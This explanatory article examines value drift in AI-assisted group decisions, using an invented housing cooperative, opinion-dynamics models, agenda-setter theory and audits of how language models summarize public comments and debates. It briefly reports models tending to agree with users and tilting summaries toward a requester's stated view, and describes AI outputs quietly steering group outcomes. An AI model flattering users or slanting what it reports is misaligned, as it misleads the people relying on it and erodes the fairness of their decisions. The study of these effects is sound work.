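# Value drift in AI-assisted collective decision-making

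## AI in group decisions and the meaning of value drift

Value drift is a lasting, cumulative change in what a community favors that results from its reliance on AI outputs in making decisions and that its members did not choose. The AI systems discussed here are language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write text in reply to instructions. Communities, companies and governments increasingly use them to do the reading and writing that group decisions involve. Research needs to establish whether these groups end up wanting something different as a result, and whether that depends on which company's model they use.

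Governments collect more surveys, complaints and public comments than their staff can read, as Beth Simone Noveck points out in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* (2026). AI can translate, sort and summarize in hours what used to take teams days or weeks, but Noveck worries that every such compression determines what stays visible and what disappears. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also lists bias in AI synthesis among the risks, but sees a possible benefit for democracy. Referendums and online consultations sacrifice depth to reach many people. AI might ease that trade-off, though claims that it will vary in credibility.

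Groups mostly ask these models for summaries, proposals, and analyses of sentiment or agreement. Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, note that researchers and practitioners have suggested using models both to summarize content and to aggregate opinion. *How Much Can AI Understand?* (2026) cites an everyday example, software that takes the minutes of meetings, as a sign of AI's growing role in group discussion. *Habermolt* (2026) describes more specialized tools: the Habermas Machine, which writes group statements (texts meant to express what the members of a group can jointly endorse), and Pol.is, which uses votes and clustering to map where participants agree and disagree. These are all forms of AI mediation, in which an AI system changes, condenses, or explains what people say to one another.

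### A cooperative and its rent rule

An invented housing cooperative of 100 members sets rent by the floor area of each flat. Rents have to rise to pay for a new roof, and some members want to base them on household income instead. Over two weeks, 64 members post comments on the message board. Most argue for or against income-based rent, but a few suggest keeping the old rule and setting up a hardship fund. The volunteer committee pastes the whole thread into a language model and asks for a one-page summary to send round, a draft rule to put to the general meeting, and an estimate of how much support there is.

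The summary, the draft rule and the estimate can each contain mistakes that a tired human secretary could also make. One member wrote that income-based rent could work if the committee kept everybody's pay slips private. The summary turns this condition into a request by describing members as supporting income-based rent and asking for privacy safeguards. The draft rule offers a choice between floor area and income, and leaves the hardship fund off the ballot because few comments mentioned it. The estimate puts support at about 60 percent because 38 of the 64 commenters sounded favorable, but the other 36 members posted nothing, so those 38 supporters are only 38 percent of the membership.

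If the model's output does change the cooperative, the influence usually has to travel along a chain:

1. Members' words: the 64 comments.
2. The model's output: the summary, the draft rule, the 60 percent.
3. The reader's view: what a member thinks of income-based rent after reading these.
4. The group's decision: the vote at the general meeting.
5. The next round of members' words: what people write a year later, when the rent comes up again or the committee wants a rule about guests.

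The last step feeds back into the model, which makes the chain a loop. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes institutions in much the same way. Citizens send in demands, the institution processes them into decisions, and it reports those decisions back in a form that guides what citizens do next. This feedback matters most for value drift, because without it changes could not build up from one decision to the next. The feedback can also pass through people who don't use the AI. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) argues that one person's changed habits of judgment can spread through families and organizations to people who never use it. In the cooperative, a member who deletes the summary unread still hears neighbors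 repeat it.

### Bias, shift, steering, drift

The chain can break at any link, which is why it helps to have separate words for what happens along it.

*Directional bias* is a systematic tendency of a model's output to lean further toward one side than the text it was given. The term describes only the text. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) measures it by scoring a text's stance (its position for or against a proposition, including how strongly the writer holds it) from 0, fully against, to 1, fully in favor. If the original scores x and the model's version scores y, the bias on that text is y − x. For example, if the comment about pay slips scores 0.6 and its rendering in the summary scores 0.8, the bias is +0.2. One such case means little, so the bias should be averaged over many texts from both sides. A model that exaggerated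 mild support and mild opposition equally would distort the debate without favoring either side. A summary can also sound even-handed and still be biased. If the comments run roughly two to one in favor, a summary that gives each side equal space leans toward the opponents.

*Opinion shift* is a measured change in a person's or group's stated view on one issue, whether or not it lasts. The cooperative can easily have directional bias without opinion shift. The summary favors one side, but members know how the new rule would affect their own rent, and their survey answers are the same before and after reading it.

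*Steering* is an AI-caused change in the group's decision in a particular direction, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose 60 members would have voted for income-based rent without the summary, and 65 do so after reading it. The rule passes either way, so the five changed votes show opinion shift but not steering. If the count had gone from 48 to 53, the same five people would have changed the outcome. Steering can also happen without changing anyone's opinion. If most members would have preferred the hardship fund, leaving it off the ballot changes the result. The same could happen if the committee adopted the rule because of the 60 percent figure, without holding a vote.

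*Value drift* requires more than influence over a single decision. Two years later, members may tire of the paperwork and vote the floor-area rule back in, in which case the model influenced one decision without changing what they favor. Suppose instead that the committee uses the model every year for rents, repairs and the waiting list, and that each summary tilts slightly toward rules based on need. Members pick up the wording, and arguments from floor area come to sound odd to them. After six years most of them favor ability to pay in nearly everything, though no meeting ever debated the principle. Before calling this value drift, one would want evidence that the preference lasts through a year without the model, that the change is larger than any single round produced, and that similar cooperatives with human secretaries did not change in the same way.

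The condition that members did not choose the change is hard to apply, because they voted every year but never on the cumulative change. *AI can slowly shift an organisation's core principles*, by Bate and Lloyd, applies the term "value drift" to this kind of change in workplaces that let AI write their summaries, justifications and policy drafts. Many small decisions go a little differently, what counts as a good reason changes, and the organization arrives at a new normal that nobody consciously picked. Bate and Lloyd compare this to the way social media altered what people expect of privacy. The comparison also shows the weak point of the idea, because communities have always changed without deciding to. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues define drift as a gradual and often unnoticed move away from a baseline, toward a state that a system would not normally reach by itself. They say explicitly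 that drift is not inherently harmful, and that repeated use of AI can also be a way of learning. They are concerned about drift that people neither notice nor manage.

Other papers use "value drift" to describe AI models rather than human communities. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) applies the term to a model that overwrites the values in the texts it summarizes, which is a form of output bias. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) applies it to simulated personas, characters that language models play, whose values change during their conversations.

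### How a model comes to lean

A language model's leanings come from how a company built it and how a customer set it up, and it has no stake in anyone's rent.

A model first learns by predicting the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet. If that text mostly presents income-based charges as fair, or mostly as a bureaucratic nuisance, the model's writing tends to reflect the more common view. Providers, the companies that train models and set their default behavior, use largely overlapping internet data. Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason that models from different companies lean the same way.

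Human ratings also shape the model's answers. People compare answers and mark the better one. The provider typically trains a second program, a reward model, to predict those marks, then adjusts the language model toward answers that score well. This training passes on the raters' tastes as well as their judgment, including a taste for smooth compromise or for being told they are right. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues note that chatbots tend to agree with their users. In the cooperative, the user is whichever committee member typed the request, so a treasurer who mentions in passing that income-based rent is long overdue might get a more favorable summary of it than a skeptic would.

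Providers also write rules for how their models should behave, sometimes called a constitution, and train the models to follow them. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that these rules, together with reward models and safety filters, shape which viewpoints a model expresses and whose values become part of public infrastructure. Their point holds even if the model is helpful, harmless and compliant in every exchange.

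The deployer, the organization that uses the model and writes its instructions for the task, is the last party to influence the output before the model runs. It may be the cooperative's committee or the firm that sold the cooperative its software. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) provides an example of careful instructions. Its prompt forbids the model to argue for or against the policy under discussion, praise or criticize the participant's stance, or try to make the participant less extreme. A deployer can also bias the output, deliberately or through one poorly worded sentence. So when two organizations get different summaries from two companies' models, the difference may come entirely from the deployers' instructions. A fair comparison of the models keeps the instructions identical and changes only the model.

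Even one company's model can change over time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that providers update models after release and that businesses fine-tune them, or train them further for their own purposes. A push that lasts six years needs a model that keeps leaning in roughly the same direction, but an update could weaken the lean, reverse it or introduce a new one without the cooperative knowing.

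### People change their minds anyway

If the members of the cooperative think differently after a month with the AI summary, that change is very weak evidence about the AI's effect, because they also spent the month talking to each other. Sunstein (1999), in *The Law of Group Polarization*, describes a regular tendency for groups to become more extreme after discussion, in the direction they already leaned. Discussion can also moderate people's choices, as it did in the experiments of *Deliberation and Polarization*, where participants divided real money between themselves and a refugee organization. Some people organize discussions in the hope of such changes. A deliberative poll, for instance, surveys a random sample of citizens before and after balanced briefing and small-group discussion.

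Human chairs and secretaries also influence group decisions. In *Agenda Influence and its Implications*, Levine and Plott observe that groups with many options usually narrow them before choosing, through committee reports, by common consent or through the chairman. The loss of an option like the hardship fund is therefore not a new problem. Facilitators, who guide a live discussion by summarizing, asking questions or prompting quiet members, have similar influence. Spada and Vreeland (2013) tested this in *Who Moderates the Moderators?* with a university class whose students discussed their own course requirements in groups of about five and then took a binding vote. The researchers randomly assigned some moderators to argue for one option while others stayed neutral, and the partisan moderators changed how students voted. Spada and Vreeland conclude that studies of deliberation may need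 to separate the moderator's effect from that of the discussion, and studies of AI moderators may need to do the same.

Measuring the effect of an AI summary requires a comparison. Comparing it with no summary shows whether summaries matter, while comparing it with a human secretary's summary shows whether the AI does better or worse than what it replaces. Neither comparison is simple to arrange inside one cooperative. If each half of the members receives a different version, the two halves will discuss what they read and blur the comparison. If everyone receives the same version, there is only one vote to observe and no way to know how it would have gone otherwise. Experiments on group decisions therefore need many groups, which makes them expensive.

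Suppose the comparison does find an effect. An accurate summary might draw attention to a pensioner's comment at the bottom of the thread, persuade ten people and change the result of the vote. That is steering by the definition above, but most members would probably welcome it. Steering becomes a problem when the output misstates what people said, or when those who lose can no longer tell whether it did. According to *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), the legitimacy of a shared decision depends on whether the people who disagreed and lost accept it. In the cooperative, this means the members who end up paying more have to believe that somebody counted honestly.

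### Which evidence bears on which link

Researchers have come at the chain from several sides, and each method reaches only part of it.

| Kind of evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical models | What would follow along the whole chain, over many rounds, if each link had a given strength | Whether real people and real models behave as the equations assume |
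| Audits of outputs | Members' words to the model's output | Whether any reader's view changes |
| Experiments on individuals | The model's output to the reader's view | What happens once people talk and vote |
| Experiments on groups | The model's output to the reader's view and the group's decision | Later rounds, unless the same groups come back |
| Observation of systems in use | Any link, including the next round of members' words | Cause, unless similar communities without the AI serve as a comparison |

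Value drift is the hardest of the four to detect. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues warn that studies of a single moment will often miss it because it builds up in small steps, and they call for measuring the same people repeatedly. For the cooperative, that would mean following many similar cooperatives for years, some with the model and some without, and periodically asking their members what they think a fair rent is.

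## Mathematical models of how a small bias can grow across a group

A mathematical model is faster and cheaper than following many cooperatives for years. A researcher writes down how each person responds to other people and to the AI, then calculates whether a small bias in the AI's output would fade, add up or grow faster and faster.

### An invisible neighbor

These models usually put opinions on the same 0-to-1 scale as stance scores. In DeGroot's 1974 model, each person repeatedly moves to a weighted average of the opinions around them, and under mild conditions the whole group ends up agreeing. Real groups seldom reach full agreement, and Friedkin and Johnsen accounted for this in 1990 by giving each person a fixed innate opinion that keeps pulling them back, so disagreement can last.

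Tsirtsis and colleagues start from Friedkin and Johnsen's model, which they note has support from experiments with people, and put an AI between the neighbors. In each round, a person averages their innate opinion with what the neighbors said after the AI has altered it:

xᵢ(t+1) = k·xᵢ(0) + (1 − k)·Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·f(xⱼ(t))

Here xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, and xᵢ(0) is their innate opinion. The weight wᵢⱼ is the share of person i's attention that goes to person j, so each person's weights add up to 1. Stubbornness, k, is the weight people put on their innate opinion. It can differ from person to person, but a single value keeps the algebra short. The function f describes how the AI changes an opinion before it reaches the reader, for instance when it polishes or explains a post.

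If f(x) = x, the AI changes nothing and the 1990 model comes back. The simplest biased AI has the form

f(x) = mx + (1 − m)v

where m, between 0 and 1, is how much of the original opinion survives. The AI leaves an opinion of exactly v alone and pulls every other opinion part of the way toward it. With m = 0.8 and v = 0.7, a neutral 0.5 becomes 0.54, an opposed 0.2 becomes 0.30, and an enthusiastic 0.9 drops to 0.86. This AI tones down its strongest supporters while still favoring their side in any group whose average is below 0.7.

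Putting this f into the update rule splits the result into three parts:

xᵢ(t+1) = k·xᵢ(0) + (1 − k)m·Σⱼ wᵢⱼ·xⱼ(t) + (1 − k)(1 − m)·v

The last part stays the same whatever people say. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe it as an "invisible neighbor" whose opinion is always v and to whom everyone listens. With k = 0.2 and m = 0.8, each person gives 20 percent of the weight to their innate opinion, 64 percent to what the neighbors really think and 16 percent to the invisible neighbor. A member of the housing cooperative would have trouble noticing that 16 percent, because it is mixed into messages from people they know.

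### How 0.04 becomes 0.09

Suppose the cooperative's average innate opinion of income-based rent is 0.5. If the AI rewrote every member's innate opinion once and nobody talked afterwards, the average would rise by a one-off bias of (1 − m)(v − 0.5) = 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

To follow the average through repeated rounds, assume that all members are equally stubborn and that everybody receives as much attention in total as they give. The second condition holds, for example, when friends influence each other equally. The network then drops out of the calculation, and the average X obeys

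X(t+1) = k·X(0) + (1 − k)·[m·X(t) + (1 − m)v]

The average starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.532, then 0.552, then 0.566. The first step is smaller than 0.04 because members keep part of their innate opinion. In the next round, the AI alters opinions it has already moved, so the shifts add up. Each step is 0.64 times the one before, because 0.64 is the weight on the neighbors' real opinions. The steps therefore sum to 0.032 / (1 − 0.64), or about 0.09, and the average settles near 0.59.

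Setting X(t+1) equal to X(t) gives the general answer:

final shift = one-off bias × (1 − k) / (k + (1 − k)(1 − m))

In the example, the factor is 0.8 / 0.36, or about 2.2. Throughout the table, m = 0.8, v = 0.7 and the average innate opinion is 0.5. Only people's stubbornness varies.

| Stubbornness k | Amplification factor | Final shift in the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.09 |
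| 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.01 |

Conversation amplifies the bias only when m(1 − k) is greater than k, which here means stubbornness below about 0.44. If people give their innate opinions at least half the weight, conversation always damps the bias, however the AI behaves.

The settled average also cannot go past v, because it is a weighted average of the innate opinion and v, in this case 56 percent and 44 percent. A group that already averaged 0.7 would not move. The choice of provider would enter the model through m and v. If a second company's AI had the same m but a v of 0.5, the cooperative's average would stay at 0.5 with that AI and rise to 0.59 with the first. Two AIs with the same m and v would have the same effect, whatever the companies' reputations.

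### Simulations on real networks

Because real AIs don't alter opinions linearly and real networks are lopsided, Tsirtsis and colleagues ran simulations on a Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower connections, and repeated them on networks from Facebook and Google Plus. For f, they used the alterations they had measured when the language model Gemma 3 12B edited human-written posts. They picked some users at random as AI adopters and passed all of their statements, and only theirs, through the AI. Each simulation lasted 100 rounds.

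On abortion, the simulated population started opposed on average and stayed opposed without the AI. As the share of adopters grew, the average moved toward support, the direction of Gemma's bias. The shift was largest when the two camps were almost equal in size and the AI favored the smaller one. When 60 percent of users were adopters, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias.

The 8.9 figure is a ratio at the top of a range, so a one-off bias of 0.01 multiplied by it is still less than a tenth of the scale. Tsirtsis and colleagues took the network and the AI's edits from data, but they drew people's innate opinions from two invented camps, centered on 0.25 and 0.75, and chose a range of values for stubbornness. They also assumed that adopters never post without the AI and that readers trust an edited post as much as an unedited one. The model doesn't specify how long a round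 takes.

Friedkin and Johnsen's model also assumes that opinions only attract each other. *Towards Consensus* (2022) points out that hearing a very different view can leave real people unmoved or even strengthen what they already thought. If an AI made a neighbor's mild message sound strident, some readers might move away from it, and the bias could then shrink or reverse as it spread.

### Switching the AI off

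Suppose the cooperative stops using the AI after the average has settled at 0.59. The members' innate opinions then pull the average back toward 0.50. The remaining shift shrinks by a fifth each round, from 0.09 to 0.07 to 0.06, and after ten rounds only about 0.01 is left. Any vote taken in the meantime still counts, so the AI may have influenced a decision. But the opinion shift persists only while the cooperative uses the AI. The model can't produce value drift because it defines the innate opinions as fixed.

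Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated a variant in which people become less stubborn as the opinions they hear move further from their innate one, and use the AI less as their own opinion moves further from the middle. The average opinion still moved in the direction of the AI's bias. It moved further when people's stubbornness was less flexible, and also when people with strong opinions were quicker to give up the AI. Both results are surprising, because in the simple formula less stubbornness and more AI use increase the shift.

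In this variant, a change could also outlast the AI, although the simulations measured only where opinions settle while the AI is running. In a hypothetical group, everyone's innate opinion is 0.5. Stubbornness is at most 0.3 and falls by 0.02 for every 0.01 of distance between a person's innate opinion and what they hear, so it reaches zero at a distance of 0.15. If the AI has brought the whole group to 0.7 by the time it is removed, nobody has any stubbornness left. They all hear 0.7 from each other and stay there, because their innate opinions, though unchanged, no longer affect them.

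The assumption that innate opinions are fixed is questionable. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, explain that these opinions represent outside conditions that influenced the group in the past, and so contain information about its history. By that reasoning, six years of AI summaries should eventually become part of that history too.

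One existing model allows for this. *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions* (2025) describes a "concatenated" version in which people begin each discussion with the opinions they held at the end of the last one. With the biased AI from the example added, the average opinion is 0.59 after the first discussion, 0.64 after the second, and 0.67 after the third. If the cooperative then drops the AI, the average stays at 0.67, because members no longer have an innate opinion of 0.5 to return to. That would be value drift, even though the AI and the conversations are the same as before. The different result depends on whether people start each debate with the opinion they reached in the last one, which the mathematics can't determine.

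### When people's words train the next model

The models so far assume that the AI's bias stays the same. But providers train new AI systems on text and ratings from people who have been using the old ones, so the AI might learn from opinions it helped to form.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this loop can entrench beliefs until alternatives fade away. In their mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown number, and each person takes a new, imprecise measurement every round. An AI combines everyone's current beliefs into one estimate, giving each belief a trust weight λ₁, and sends the estimate back to the group, where each person gives it a trust weight λ₂. A weight of 1 means taking the stated confidence at face value. People treat the AI's estimate as independent evidence even though it partly consists of their own earlier beliefs,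 so they count the same evidence twice and become too confident. The AI includes this inflated confidence in its next estimate, which inflates theirs further.

The effect of this feedback loop depends on how much confidence returns to the group on each pass. In a group of N − 1 people and one AI, each unit of confidence returns as (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ units. When that number is 1 or less, everyone converges on the truth. Above 1, the returned confidence grows exponentially while real measurements add up only at a steady rate, so errors from the early rounds outweigh everything people learn later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group then has no chance of settling on the right answer. With 100 people, this happens when both trust weights are only slightly above 0.1.

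The threshold looks alarmingly low because it falls as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues concede that people tend to discount a large crowd more heavily than a few friends, and that fact-checking, or knowledge the AI gets from elsewhere, would work against lock-in. The result also concerns questions with a correct answer, and the question of what rent is fair has none. A group deciding a question of value might still become falsely confident because it keeps hearing its own views. Since the AI in this model has no bias of its own, chance determines which belief gets locked in. Two cooperatives using the same AI could therefore lock in different beliefs, and an observer who compared only one cooperative per provider might wrongly attribute the difference to the providers.

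Qiu and colleagues simulated the process in ordinary language, using the language model GPT-4.1 Nano to play 100 people. Each person held a view on a topic from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In every round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which had read and summarized all their views. On all four topics the views converged near one end of the scale, around 0.1 or 0.9. In one case the group began evenly split and finished at about 0.9 after 200 rounds.

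These were language models told how much to trust an authority, and they received no new evidence. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that such models can stand in for people. In the study, 391 people gave their views on topics such as universal basic income, read three messages from peers, and gave their views again. A language model then received each participant's profile and the same messages. As the title indicates, the simulated participants poorly reproduced how the real ones changed their minds. The convergence that Qiu and colleagues found may therefore reflect the behavior of GPT-4.1 Nano more than that of people.

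Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT through another website over about a year. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. They also looked for sudden changes of slope on the dates when the site switched to a new version of a model, because they reasoned that most other influences change gradually. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches. Results on some other measures were less clear, especially for the last GPT-3.5 Turbo update. When they followed the most active 1 percent of users and controlled for who was writing, all six measures pointed toward less variety, but only two were statistically significant.

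This evidence is suggestive, and Qiu and colleagues themselves call it early-stage. They aren't sure why the drops occurred. A new version may be better at certain tasks and so attract more messages about them. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also an imperfect measure of what they favor, since someone who asks only about abortion for a month may not have changed their mind about it.

A group's opinions can also become more alike without their average shifting. *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops* (Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner, 2026) models a platform that predicts each person's opinion and shows them content to match. People talk to their neighbors, and the platform retrains on the opinions they then express. Take two members with innate opinions of 0.2 and 0.8 who give equal weight to their own starting point and to each other. Without the platform, they settle at 0.4 and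 0.6. If the platform's prediction makes up half of each person's starting point, they settle at 0.44 and 0.56, and if it makes up nine-tenths, at 0.49 and 0.51. The average stays at 0.5 throughout, and the predictions are correct. In its summary of this work, the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026) stresses that even perfectly accurate predictions make opinions more alike. A test for directional bias would not detect this effect. Here again the innate opinions are fixed, so the original disagreement returns if the platform is removed.

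*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) drops the innate opinions and returns to DeGroot's averaging. People start with different pieces of information, and an AI repeatedly retrains on their beliefs and reports back. The AI permanently changes how much each person's information counts. Once the group reaches agreement, removing the AI changes nothing, because nobody has an innate opinion to return to.

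Segregation can distort a group's final belief even without AI. Suppose a majority makes up two-thirds of a group, and people are five times as likely to be connected to someone on their own side as to someone on the other. The formulas of Acemoglu and colleagues then give the majority 76 percent of the influence on the final belief, although it holds only 67 percent of the information. If both sides rely on the AI equally and its training data give the majority more than 80 percent of the weight, the AI always makes this distortion worse. Giving extra weight to the minority can help, but only when segregation is moderate. Otherwise it overcorrects, or the two sides talk too little to limit the AI's error.

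Acemoglu and colleagues' main result is that when the AI retrains quickly, practically no way of weighting the data improves learning across the whole range of networks and usage patterns they consider, because the AI keeps training on beliefs that it has just influenced. When it retrains slowly, such weightings exist. They also find that separate, local AIs, each trained on one topic by the community that knows about it, bring beliefs about every topic closer to the truth than having no AI at all. This finding assumes that each community relies on its own topic's AI more than outsiders do.

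Studies of personalization fit these models only loosely. In the simulations of *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), writing stayed most varied when each author had personalized feedback and became least varied when everyone's text fed back into one shared model, though the paper warns that this order may not hold universally. Qiu and colleagues think personalization would merely replace one big echo chamber with many small ones. Both could be right, since a community can remain diverse while each member gets stuck in their own views.

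### The power of whoever writes the draft

An AI can also change what a group decides without changing what anybody thinks. In the cooperative, the AI wrote the rule that went to the general meeting, and members could accept it or keep the old one. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) worked out how much power this gives whoever writes the proposal, using the example of an official who wants the largest public budget that voters will approve.

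The possible rent rules lie on a scale from 0 (floor area only) to 10 (income only). The current rule, the status quo, is at 2. The median member, with half of the others on either side, prefers 5. In this model, members vote for whichever rule is closer to their own ideal, and vote yes when the two are equally close. A proposal of 8 and the current rule are both three points from the median member's ideal, so the median member votes yes. Everyone who wants more than 5 does too, and the proposal passes. A drafter can therefore get a rule as high as 8 passed, even though a majority would rather have 5 than 8, because members never get to vote on 5.

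The worse the status quo, the more extreme a proposal the drafter can pass. If the current rule were at 4, nothing above 6 would pass, but if it were at 0, the drafter could get 10. Romer and Rosenthal give the example of school budgets in Oregon, where the amount a district could spend without a vote depended on its spending in 1916. Districts with a low limit needed voters to approve nearly all their spending, and rejecting the budget could leave the schools with almost nothing. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that these districts would spend more.

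An AI can affect the outcome this way without having a goal of its own. If one company's model happens to draft a rule at 4 and another's drafts one at 7, either would beat the current rule, so the choice of model decides the rent. Members would approve any proposal between 2 and 8, so their vote does not limit the AI's influence within that range. The vote may even look like an endorsement, because a majority approved the rule.

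The result is also harder to undo than an opinion shift. Once the rule is set at 8, it stays there until somebody proposes another, whether or not the cooperative still uses the AI. Members may go on preferring 5 for years. This is steering with a lasting effect on the rules, but it is not value drift unless living under the new rule gradually changes what members consider fair.

The drafter's power comes from being the only one who can make a proposal. If another member can put 6 on the ballot against 8, then 6 wins, because the median member and everyone below prefer it. Another member can then beat 6 with 5, and nothing beats 5. This works only if rival drafts are easy to write and put on the ballot, and if members compare the options in pairs. If everyone marks a single favorite instead, supporters of 4, 5 and 6 can split their votes and let 8 win. The rival drafts also have to differ,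 and three members who ask the same AI for a counterproposal may get 7, 7.5 and 8. AI can also weaken the drafter's monopoly, since a member who could never have written a formal rule can now produce one in a minute.

Rosenthal later acknowledged in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. It assumes one vote, full turnout and a drafter who knows what every voter wants. A committee can also rewrite the AI's draft before the vote, in which case the committee holds the power.

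But allowing more than one vote doesn't necessarily help. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies a drafter who can make one proposal after another, each put to a vote against whatever passed last. Suppose a drafter and two neighbors, Ana and Ben, share a repair fund of 90 equally. The drafter proposes 59 for himself, 31 for Ana and nothing for Ben. Ana gains 1, so she votes yes. Next he proposes 89 for himself, nothing for Ana and 1 for Ben. Ben gains 1, so he votes yes. Ana and Ben don't think ahead here, but Ali and colleagues show that in many settings, including the division of money, the drafter gets his favorite outcome even when voters do, whatever the original status quo was. When the options lie on a single scale, as with the rent rule, a majority can still keep 5 once it is in place. A cooperative that lets the same AI draft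 every revision of a complicated budget has less protection, unless other people can put their own versions to a vote.

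## Audits of what models change when they summarize, rewrite or classify opinions

The formulas in the previous section assume that the AI's bias is known. To find out what real models do, researchers audit them by giving them texts with known content and comparing the output with those texts. In the housing cooperative, an audit would compare the summary, the draft rule and the estimate of support with the 64 comments, but it would not check whether anybody read them.

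### Whose comments reach the summary

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduced DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing summaries of public comments. For each of ten questions, such as whether to accept more refugees or how to change tipping, 300 Americans wrote an opinion. Five language models summarized samples of these 3,000 opinions, and another 4,500 people judged the results. Each judge first wrote their own view, then rated a summary on how well it represented that view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it.

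Because human judges are expensive, the researchers trained a small language model on these ratings to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary. They used it to grade 18 summarizers on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5 Mini came first with 0.622, and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B came last with 0.550. On the judges' five-point scale, those scores are about 4.0 and 3.4, so the choice of model made a modest difference. Scores improved as the number of opinions in the input rose from 10 to about 100, then leveled off.

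Summaries represented unusual opinions less well. The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives, and asked the writers whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Those who said it did were represented less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The researchers then used software to pick out opinions that were unlike others on the same side or theme, such as the argument that tariffs restart conversations about race. These scored about 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. The two methods mostly identified different people. Many of those who felt they were in a minority had written something quite common, and people who wrote unusual comments often didn't realize it.

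Across all ten questions, the gap for unusual opinions averaged 0.036, or about 0.3 of a point on the five-point scale, compared with 0.001 for opinions picked at random. It was nearly the same for every summarizer, between 0.031 and 0.040, so a cooperative could not avoid it by changing providers. Such a summary would tend to underrepresent ideas like the hardship fund, which only a few members mentioned. Unusual opinions can be on either side, so the gap becomes a directional bias only when most of them are on the same side.

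Part of the gap may come from the scoring model, which might be better at detecting common opinions in a summary than unusual ones. Its scores correlate with individual human ratings at only about 0.48, where 1 would be a perfect correlation and 0 would be none.

The order of the comments made no consistent difference in tests of GPT-5 Mini and a mid-sized Qwen3 model on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments. Comments at the start, middle and end did about equally well. These results don't support the paper's introduction, which lists order bias among the findings.

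### Speakers in the middle of a debate

*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) examines what a reader can learn about each speaker from AI summaries of debates. Five models summarized 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. A separate model then tried to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from the summary alone, and the researchers measured how similar the reconstruction was to the original speech. A summary that credits one member's proposal to another scores badly on this test, although it would pass many standard ones. Three human annotators checked 30 of the reconstructions and judged 96 percent of them accurate.

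Cunningham and colleagues fitted a curve for each model showing how this similarity depends on when a person spoke. The scores below are calculated from their published coefficients, and the maximum is 1. The first three columns of numbers are for summaries written in one step, and the last three are for a longer procedure they propose as a remedy.

| Model | First speaker | Middle | Last | First, remedy | Middle, remedy | Last, remedy |
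|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When Claude Sonnet 4 summarized a debate in one step, a person who spoke halfway through scored less than half as high as the first speaker. The gap was much smaller with GPT-5. The two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, left out many of the middle speakers.

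Telling the models to give equal attention to all speakers had no significant effect on this pattern. Hierarchical summarizing made coverage more even with all five models, though with the Claude models this was partly because the first speakers were covered less. In this method, the model first summarizes each speech separately under fixed headings: the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and the proposals. It then merges all the positions into one text, all the arguments into another, and so on, and writes the final summary from these texts. Without the merging step, Phi-4's coverage became more lopsided than before, as its score for the last speaker rose to 0.55 while the middle speaker's stayed at 0.08.

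Differences between models may partly explain why order mattered here but not in DeliberationBank, since the GPT-5 family shows little order effect in either study. The tests also differ. The parliamentary test measures whether the summary credits a point to the person who made it. DeliberationBank counts an opinion as represented if the summary contains its content, even if that content came from someone else's comment, and among 1,000 short comments someone else has usually made the same point. The cooperative's thread is somewhere in between, because members can read it as a list of arguments or as a record of what their neighbors think.

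After controlling for speaking order, the Claude models also covered speeches from left-of-center parties more completely than those from other parties. Phi-4 did the same once hierarchical summarizing had stopped it from dropping so many speakers. The gap came mainly from omissions, and the summaries did not attribute more invented positions to the right. A summary can therefore be biased toward one side even if every sentence in it is accurate.

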